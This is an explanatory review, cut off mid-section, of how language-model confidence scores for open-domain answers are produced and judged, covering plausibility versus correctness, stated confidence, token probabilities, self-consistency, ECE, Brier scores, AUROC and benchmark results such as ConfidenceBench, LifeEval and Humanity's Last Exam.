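# Using plausibility scores from language models to calibrate confidence in answers to open-domain questions

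## What plausibility and confidence scores mean and how they are judged

A language model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so people who rely on its answers want a score that shows how far to trust each one. Researchers have several ways of producing such scores and often test them on open-domain questions, which a model answers without a passage to read or a list of options to pick from. For example, a model asked several times "Who was the third president of the United States?" might answer Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, James Monroe and George Washington. Each of these candidate answers can get a score.

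### Looking right and being right

The plausibility of an answer depends on how well it fits the question, such as whether it is the right kind of thing, comes from the right period and has a familiar name. The probability that it is correct also depends on anything else one knows for or against it. For example, John Adams is a very plausible answer to "Who was the third US president?" because he was a founder and held the office at about the right time. But for anyone who knows the order of the early presidents, the probability that he is correct is close to zero, since Adams was second and Jefferson third. For someone who knows only that the third president was an early American politician, the plausibility and probability of that answer are nearly the same.

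In *Wrong Answers Can Also Be Useful*, Mozafari, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) define a plausibility score as a measure of how likely an answer is to appear correct, whether or not it is. In their example, a question asks for the capital of the USA, and New York might score 0.95 and Memphis 0.15, although both are wrong. They built a dataset, PlausibleQA, around these scores. They use "candidate answer" in the dataset to mean only wrong answers, although the term usually includes the right answer too.

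Plausibility scores also differ from probabilities in that the scores of rival answers can add up to more than 100. Only one person was the third US president, so the probabilities of the possible answers cannot total more than 100%. Plausibility scores of 90 for Jefferson, 85 for Adams, 70 for Monroe and 55 for Washington are sensible even though they total 300.

People also sometimes judge another answer to be more plausible than the official one. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), annotators rated each option of a multiple-choice question separately. In more than 20% of the sampled questions, the option with the highest average rating was not the one the benchmark counts as correct. Flaws in the benchmarks explain some of these mismatches, since many of the mismatched questions were ambiguous or had options that did not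 fit.

A harder problem is that a model may give something close to plausibility even when the prompt requests a probability of being correct. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, supplied answers to five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and had each model write only the probability that the answer was right. The reference answer got just 0.056 more, on average, than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The right answer scored lower in 22% of the pairs and the same in 46%, which leaves it ahead in only about a third. Yet the models could give low numbers: an answer borrowed from a different question, usually of the wrong kind altogether, averaged 0.183, against 0.761 for the plausible wrong answers. (That last contrast flatters the models a little, because Kim and Kang used borrowed answers only where no other model had erred, and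 those were easier questions.)

Wording also affected confidence. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, lists several accepted forms of each answer. The models gave the main form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative, though both were correct. When Kim and Kang supplied that alternative, the plausible wrong answer scored slightly higher than the right one. So in these models, confidence seems to depend much more on how natural an answer looks than on whether it is true. The experiment did not test whether much larger models do the same with supplied answers.

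### Four sources of a score

The most direct way to get a confidence score is to have the model write one. Researchers call this stated or verbalised confidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) prompts the model for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, to two decimal places. A reply might be "Thomas Jefferson, 0.95". This method works with any model that returns text.

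Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by showing a model a question and a proposed answer, with the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to (A) as its next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model assigns 0.8 to (A) for "Thomas Jefferson", P(True) is 0.8, even if the model would write a different percentage when asked for one. The method needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

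Sequence probability is the chance that the model writes exactly this answer. A model produces text token by token, so the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to "Thomas" as the first token and 0.9 to "Jefferson" after it. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because they have more factors, so researchers often take the *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens. Here that gives √0.36 = 0.6.

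Self-consistency is the share of repeated samples that agree with the answer being judged. An example prompt from Kadavath and colleagues lists five attempts at the presidential question: Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson, Washington. Jefferson's self-consistency is 40%, and Monroe's is 20%. Kadavath and colleagues put the five attempts into the prompt and then measured P(True) for one of them, rather than using the count itself. Including the attempts improved the model's judgement of short answers.

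These four numbers can differ widely for the same answer. Sequence probability is split among wordings, so "Jefferson" takes probability away from "Thomas Jefferson" even though they are the same answer. Self-consistency ignores wording if answers are counted by meaning, but a model that repeats the same popular mistake every time scores 100%. The prompt also affects sequence probability. Kim and Kang held each model's answer fixed and measured its length-adjusted sequence probability after the bare question and in the prompt that had produced the answer. The average rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so a token-probability score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing which prompt it came from.

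### Scoring alone, in a list or in pairs

Scoring methods also differ in how many candidates each prompt includes. Pointwise scoring uses a separate prompt for each candidate, such as "Is John Adams correct? Yes or no." Listwise scoring puts all the candidates in one prompt, for instance with a request to rate Jefferson, Adams, Monroe and Washington from 0 to 100. Pairwise scoring compares two candidates, as in "Which is more likely to be correct, Jefferson or Adams?"

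Listwise scoring takes only one prompt per question, but Mozafari and colleagues found that the scores were often multiples of five. Pairwise scoring gives finer distinctions but takes far more computation. Ten candidates make 90 ordered pairs, so PlausibleQA's 10,000 questions required 900,000 comparisons. Pairwise scoring can also compare answers to different questions. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) prompts the model to pick which of two questions it is more confident of having answered correctly.

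A preference shows only that one answer is more plausible than another, though, not that it is correct. Adams is a more plausible guess than Washington for the third US president, but both are wrong. In PlausibleQA, the preferred answer in every comparison is wrong by design. Kadavath and colleagues found the same limit with multiple-choice questions. Their models gave well-calibrated probabilities when choosing among listed options, which requires only judging the options against each other. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse.

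### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated if it agrees with frequency: of the answers that get 70%, 70% are right. This is a property of a set of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, and as Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out, no confidence other than 0 or 1 can match one outcome exactly. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram. Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number:

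$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n_b* is the number in bin *b*, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. A value of zero means perfect calibration.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each probability *p_i* and the outcome *y_i*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

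$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. You draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you win, counting a tie as half a win. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random ranking gives 0.5.

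Suppose a model gives ten answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets seven right. All ten fall into one bin, with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7, so ECE is 0.20. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum, and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The sum is 2.50, which divided by ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.25.

If every confidence score is 70% instead of 90%, ECE drops to 0. The Brier score improves to 0.21, since the squared error is now 0.09 for each right answer and 0.49 for each wrong one. AUROC stays at 0.5 because every right answer still has the same score as every wrong one. The scores are now perfectly calibrated, but they don't help a user find the three errors.

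Two further ways of scoring the same ten answers show what is missing:

| Confidence in the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all (seven right) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% for all (seven right) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 100% for five (all right), 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 50% for five (all right), 20% for five (two right) | 0.35 | 0.265 | 0.86 |

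With scores of 100% and 40%, calibration is still perfect, and the user now knows to check the five answers scored at 40%, which include all three errors. Scores of 50% and 20% rank the answers just as well, but they are too low to use as probabilities, and their Brier score is the worst in the table. Doubling them fixes both problems. If all ten answers are scored at 70%, however, no formula applied to the scores can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

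In weather forecasting, the equivalent of the flat 70% is a climatological forecast, which repeats the historical record for the date. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking sharpness, meaning that they spread probability too widely. Training can push a language model in the same direction. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward for correct answers minus the squared error of its stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise.

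The Brier score reflects both properties. In the Murphy decomposition, familiar from weather forecasting, the score equals calibration error minus resolution, plus a term fixed by overall accuracy. Resolution measures how far accuracy in the different confidence groups departs from overall accuracy. For the ten answers, the accuracy term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Stating 90% confidence throughout adds a calibration error of 0.04, and splitting the answers into groups with 100% and 40% confidence subtracts a resolution of 0.09.

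*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports real data in which stated confidence and agreement among samples had statistically indistinguishable ECEs (0.036 and 0.043), but agreement had more than twice the resolution. The two ECEs come from somewhat different sets of questions, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, someone choosing by ECE alone would have had no reason to prefer agreement among samples.

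Whether calibration or ranking matters more depends on the use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that AUROC is less useful for deployment because adding the same amount to every confidence score leaves it unchanged. Their objection is fair when someone must decide whether a 70% chance of being right is high enough to act on. But an editor who has time to check only twenty answers out of a hundred needs only the ranking to choose which ones.

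### Honest reports and awkward bins

The Brier score has another merit, which is that nobody can improve their expected score by misreporting. Suppose an answer has a true chance *p* of being right and the model reports *r*. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when *r* = *p*. With *p* = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9, as in the ten-answer example. Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they actually believe.

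Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. One example is the unsquared distance between the report and the outcome. At *p* = 0.7, an honest report receives an average penalty of 0.42, while a report of 100% receives only 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

The leftover term *p*(1 − *p*) is larger for uncertain questions than for easy ones, so Brier scores from different question sets can't be compared directly. A useful reference point is the expected score of someone who guesses at random and reports the true chance of being right. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses four-option questions, so that person would report 25% and have an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

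ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as the flat 70% already showed, and it also depends on where the bin edges fall. Suppose five answers get 61% confidence and all are right, while five others get 79% and two are right. With five bins, each 20 points wide, all ten answers fall in the bin from 60% to 80%, where average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so ECE is 0. With ten bins, the two groups fall in separate bins, each with a 39-point gap between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is 0.39. The answers and their confidence scores are the same in both cases, and the scores are misleading because the less accurate group has the higher confidence.

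Real confidence scores make calibration harder to measure because they cluster at a few values. Dai and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond 0–100* that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's stated confidences. This clustering, or saturation, leaves most bins sparse or empty, so a few crowded bins determine the expected calibration error (ECE). It also produces ties, which make it harder to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

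The choice of prompt can affect a comparison of confidence scores more than the choice of bins. When Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token probability, switching from ten-bin ECE to other estimators changed the gap between the two by at most 0.027, while changing the prompt in which they read the token probability changed it by 0.287.

### From candidates to a probability

Getting a usable probability for an open-domain answer takes several steps. The question comes with no answer options, so the model first generates candidates, such as Jefferson, Adams, Monroe and Washington. It then scores them, for example at 90, 85, 70 and 55. Jefferson and Adams have similar scores, so pairwise comparisons can help separate them. A Bradley-Terry model, which infers each candidate's strength from its wins and losses, can turn the results back into scores.

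Normalising then divides each score by the total. Without any adjustment from the comparisons, Jefferson's 90 out of 300 becomes 30% and Adams's 85 becomes 28%. The shares add up to 100% even if the right answer never made the list, and 30% may be far too low for a model that reliably gets such questions right. To check, one can count how often a leading candidate with a share near 30% is correct across many questions with known answers. If it is correct 60% of the time, the confidence to report is 60%. This conversion may not hold outside the conditions in which it was measured. Kim and Kang found that a conversion fitted to token probabilities under one prompt did not carry over to another.

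## How well the confidence that models state matches their accuracy

If a model could accurately state the probability that its answer is correct, most of the steps described earlier would be unnecessary. Researchers have tested this since 2022, first by training a model to state its confidence and then by asking models for it without that training. Answers given with higher stated confidence are usually somewhat more likely to be correct, but models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and can be underconfident on easy ones.

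### From training to asking

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model, to state its confidence after each answer as a percentage or a word such as "medium". They used arithmetic because they could generate questions of many types and difficulties. For each type, they measured how often GPT-3 was right and used that rate as the target confidence. If it got 30% of one kind of subtraction question right, every example of that kind was labeled 30%, whether or not the particular answer was correct. Some labels were therefore poor. For example, 10 × 10 = 100 could get a low confidence label because GPT-3 usually failed at multiplying two-digit numbers.

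The training set had about 10,000 additions and subtractions, and the tests used other kinds of question. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, better than a constant confidence chosen on the training set (0.341) and the length-adjusted token probability of the answer (0.374). But on multiplication and division, stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as the constant (0.153) and worse than token probability (0.104). Calibration therefore carried over only partly to new kinds of question. The model was also underconfident on the questions with several right answers, which GPT-3 found much easier than the training questions.

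Fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as the full training, which suggested that models might need little teaching. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used neither training nor examples. Their simplest prompt asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct. They tried it on ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat, with 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The questions came without answer options, and another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

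Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with what they call the model's conditional probability. They estimated it by sampling ten answers and taking the share that agreed with the most common one, so in practice they were measuring self-consistency. The table gives ECE for the two OpenAI models:

| Model and questions | Self-consistency | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
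| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT, SciQ | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| ChatGPT, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

In the last column, the model gives four guesses with a probability for each, and only the guess with the highest probability counts. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. On SciQ, asking for four guesses removed more than 70% of the error that remained with one guess. On TruthfulQA, where the typical wrong answer is very plausible because it is a popular belief, an error of about 0.20 remained.

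Small changes to the prompt also affected calibration. When ChatGPT gave its answer first and its confidence in a second message, ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.068 to 0.131. Reasoning step by step before answering did not noticeably improve it. Phrases such as "almost certain" worked about as well as numbers if the researchers converted each phrase into a probability using its accuracy on other questions.

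Lower ECE did not always mean more useful confidence. When Llama 2 stated its confidence on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.071, so the confidence was closer to the right level on average. But it separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with Tian and colleagues' measure of ranking falling from 0.865 to 0.793. The Brier score, which they calculated after rescaling the confidences, also got worse, rising from 0.156 to 0.186.

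### Asking or sampling

Stated confidence has done less well in later free-answer tests. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts. The ECE of stated confidence ranged from 0.11 to 0.45 on TriviaQA and from 0.33 to 0.61 on FreshQA. Self-consistency over ten samples had a lower ECE than stated confidence for every model setting they reported on both question sets, whereas Tian and colleagues had found the opposite for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

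The two results may not conflict. Yang and colleagues showed each model its own full response and asked for its confidence separately, which resembles the two-message prompt that had worked badly for ChatGPT. They also tested different models. Together, the results show that neither asking models for their confidence nor sampling is always better.

### ConfidenceBench

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of judging free answers. For ConfidenceBench (July 2026), ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 four-option questions, kept them private so that models could not train on them, and ran 15 models on the full set three times. There are four groups of fifty:

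- Spatial questions, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
- Calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Questions about a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter book.
- Questions that nobody could answer without direct access to the facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

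The researchers prompted models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, with 25 meaning a random guess. If a model refused or gave an unreadable answer, the researchers picked an option at random and recorded 25% confidence. Most refusals were on the questions about words in texts, usually because the model would not reproduce copyrighted material.

In the table, the first three columns of figures come from ffrench-Constant and colleagues. The last column is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is the Brier score a model would get by stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

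| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of flat confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
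| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
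| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103. The bottom five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score expected from honest random guessing.

This baseline can mislead because a guesser who is right 25% of the time and always states 25% scores better than a model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, slightly worse than the random guesser, but it would have scored a worse 0.220 by stating 67% on every question. Its confidence therefore carried information about which answers were right. Of the five models that did worse than the baseline, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored much worse than it would have by stating its average accuracy on every question. Nearly all its stated confidences were either close to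 25% or above 80%, and it was especially overconfident on the spatial and word questions.

Of the two leaders, Claude Opus 4.6 beat its flat confidence by 0.079 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beat its own by 0.040 (last column), so Gemini's score is due more to getting more answers right. The human tester had the largest margin, 0.103.

On the unanswerable questions, the better models mostly gave a confidence of 25% but were right considerably more often than that. Perhaps some options were more plausible than others, which made guesses better than random. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse, at 0.121, at high effort.

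ConfidenceBench can show only a limited amount about open-domain answers because models pick from a list that always includes the right answer. The prompt also specifies how confident a model should be when guessing. The human comparison uses one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's accuracies in the four categories (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) average 66%, not the reported 70.5%, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since.

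### Hard and easy questions

Whether a model is overconfident depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, using preregistered analyses. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

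That average combines overconfidence on some tests with underconfidence on others. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time but stated 86% confidence. On SciQ, which Michael and colleagues presented with four options, OpenAI's o3 was right 98% of the time but stated 83% confidence. The models were also mostly underconfident on reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, and mostly overconfident on true-or-false trivia. People show the same pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

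A simple explanation is that confidence is only loosely related to difficulty. If accuracy ranges from 35% to 98% across tests but confidence stays between 80% and 90%, the model will be overconfident on the hard tests and underconfident on the easy ones. An overall figure such as 9 points therefore depends on the mix of questions. With more SciQ questions and fewer logic puzzles, the same models would have looked less overconfident.

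Results on SciQ allow a rough comparison between answering freely and choosing from options. Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questions without options and measured an ECE of 0.201. Michael and colleagues included the options and measured an ECE of 0.05 for GPT-4o, which was slightly underconfident. The options probably explain part of the difference, since they make the questions much easier, but GPT-4o is also a newer model. SciQ also lists only one official answer per question, so a free answer that is acceptable but different may count as wrong.

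To change the difficulty without changing the kind of question, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval. A LifeEval question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, for example an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the true probability:

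$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

Here *k* is the guess, *r* the allowed error in years, *a* the age already reached and *s* the sex. *S_i* is the chance of surviving from age *a* to age *i*, and *q_i* is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. Because the formula gives a probability for each guess, the researchers can judge a single stated confidence without grouping many right and wrong answers.

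When a larger error was allowed, the models' stated confidence rose, but by less than the true chance of being correct. With an allowed error of one year, stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. With 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

The five models sold as reasoning models did much better here than the six chat models:

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
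|---|---|---|
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The value in the last row would be 1 for a model whose confidence did not depend on difficulty, and it was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3. The two groups' guesses were almost equally good, so the difference between the groups comes from their confidence.

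Some reasoning models may have memorized the life tables, which are public. An automated judge found strong signs of this in 71% to 72% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such signs in only one of 751 responses and still had an ECE of 0.040, so a model can be well calibrated without using memorized tables.

Reasoning did not prevent overconfidence on the logic puzzles. Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered 42% of them correctly but stated 81% confidence. These figures cover only 86 of the 230 puzzles, because the researchers dropped any puzzle that at least one model had failed to answer in a usable form. LifeEval also suits models that can reason from population statistics to an estimate, whereas many trivia questions leave nothing to work out.

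### Why more accurate models look better calibrated

ConfidenceBench and the study by Michael and colleagues both rank models by calibration scores, and Yang and colleagues argue that such rankings mix calibration with accuracy. Take a model that states the same confidence *q* for every answer and is right a fraction *a* of the time. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = |a-q|, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = q^2 + a(1-2q)$$

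Suppose two models always state 90% confidence, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30, and their Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.33. The first looks far better calibrated, although both state the same confidence for every question. Across 40 comparisons between real models, a larger advantage in accuracy also tended to come with a larger advantage in ECE, with a correlation of magnitude 0.67.

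Yang and colleagues propose three fairer comparisons:

- Instance-aligned calibration keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- Distribution-aligned calibration keeps every answer but changes the weights until both models have the same accuracy. To bring a model from 80% down to 60%, each right answer counts 0.75 times and each wrong answer twice.
- Candidate-aligned calibration puts both models' answers in a shared pool, and each model scores every answer in it.

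Two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model show how much the choice matters. On TriviaQA, the 7-billion-parameter version was right 41.4% of the time and the 72-billion-parameter version 71.7%. These are the ECEs of their stated confidence:

| Comparison | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, own answers | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Questions both got right or both got wrong | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Larger model reweighted to 41.4% accuracy | 0.328 | 0.400 |
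| Shared pool of both models' answers | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model's lead disappears in the second row and reverses in the third, then returns when both models score the same answers. Across 720 comparisons covering several models, five question sets and three sources of confidence, the better-calibrated model changed in 265. Some of those changes may be noise, since 122 of the 265 recurred in at least 95% of the samples when the researchers resampled the questions.

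The corrections can also introduce bias, because reweighting can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. In the earlier example of ten answers, five had 100% confidence and were all right, while five had 40% confidence and two of them were right. Reweighting from 70% accuracy to 40% cuts the weight of each right answer to 0.57 and doubles the weight of each wrong one. The answers with 40% confidence then count as right only 16% of the time, and ECE rises from 0 to 0.17. Keeping only shared outcomes can cause a similar bias, since only the stronger model got most of the removed questions right.

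A reversal is therefore good evidence that the more accurate model's original lead depended on its accuracy, but weak evidence that the less accurate model is better calibrated. The ordinary ECE on a certain kind of question is still the relevant number for deciding how far to trust a model's stated confidence of 80% on such questions. The corrections matter more when evaluating claims that larger models or reasoning models are better at judging their own answers.

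With reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 45% to 60%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.452 to 0.338. But after the results were reweighted to equalize accuracy, ECE was slightly higher with reasoning (0.474) than without it (0.452). LifeEval gives firmer evidence that reasoning can improve calibration, because its reasoning and chat models had nearly equal accuracy without reweighting.

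### Scoring other models' answers

The shared pool changes the task as well as the comparison, because each model must also score answers it did not give. Normally a model scores only its own answer, so one that answers "John Adams" when asked for the third US president never scores Thomas Jefferson. Suppose another model answers "Thomas Jefferson", and both models score both names. If the first model gives Adams 90% and Jefferson 30%, both scores are badly wrong, but a test of its own answer alone would record only the first error.

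A shared pool can also show whether a model favours its own answers, by consistently scoring them above equally correct answers from the other model. If the first model gives both Adams and Jefferson 90%, it is overconfident but is not favouring its own answer. Yang and colleagues point out this use of the pool, but the averages in the table above combine scores for a model's own answers with scores for the other model's, so they do not show the size of any preference.

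The wording of the prompt can add to overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite experiments in which models trained to follow instructions were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. This may have affected one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, in which the models judged supplied answers, about half of them false. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96% confidence on average, although only 52% of the answers were right. OpenAI's o3 stated 54%, so the framing did not make every model overconfident.

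### Figures for the newest models

Companies rarely publish how well their models' stated confidence matches accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included such results.

We found no measurements of calibration error for the confidence stated by Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, either on multiple-choice questions or on free-answer tests such as SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, may contain some.

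The most recent figures for leading models on a large public test come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale AI, which runs a leaderboard for the exam, uses each model's stated confidence to calculate a root-mean-square calibration error. The calculation squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's results as of 18 February 2026. The last column of the table adds the error to the accuracy to show the confidence an overconfident model would have to state on every question to get the same error.

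| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Constant confidence with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 points | 89% |

The first three errors are similar, but Gemini was right more often, so it had less room to be overconfident. Its error of 50 points was close to the 54 it would have had if it had claimed certainty every time. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro were much further from their own limits. Yet Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 had tied on ConfidenceBench, where most questions were far easier for both.

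The exam has both multiple-choice and short-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and the published errors combine the two, so they don't measure free answers alone. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of those for the text-only chemistry and biology questions were. A model that confidently gives the right answer to one of these questions is marked wrong and so looks overconfident.

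For newer models, the available evidence is about whether they answer or decline. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Claude Fable 5, that model ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, but only 15th on a measure of how well models avoid giving a wrong answer when they could decline or admit ignorance. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Neither result measures calibration, because a model that answers nearly every question could still state 30% confidence when it is guessing.

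## How models produce a stated confidence and how training changes it

A language model generates its stated confidence one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the number matches the model's accuracy. Researchers have searched open models for the internal signals that determine the number and have changed the training that shapes it. Most of their evidence suggests that models have more information about their likely errors than their stated confidence conveys.

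### When the number takes shape

Language models process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations, which can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Researchers can therefore test whether a model forms its confidence only when asked for it.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Google's open model Gemma 3 27B a TriviaQA question, the model's own answer and then a request for a confidence rating. They altered the activations at the line break just after the answer, which could not yet contain any information about the request. This raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25, while the same change one token later had no effect. At the last token before the rating, the effect was strongest at layers 30 to 35.

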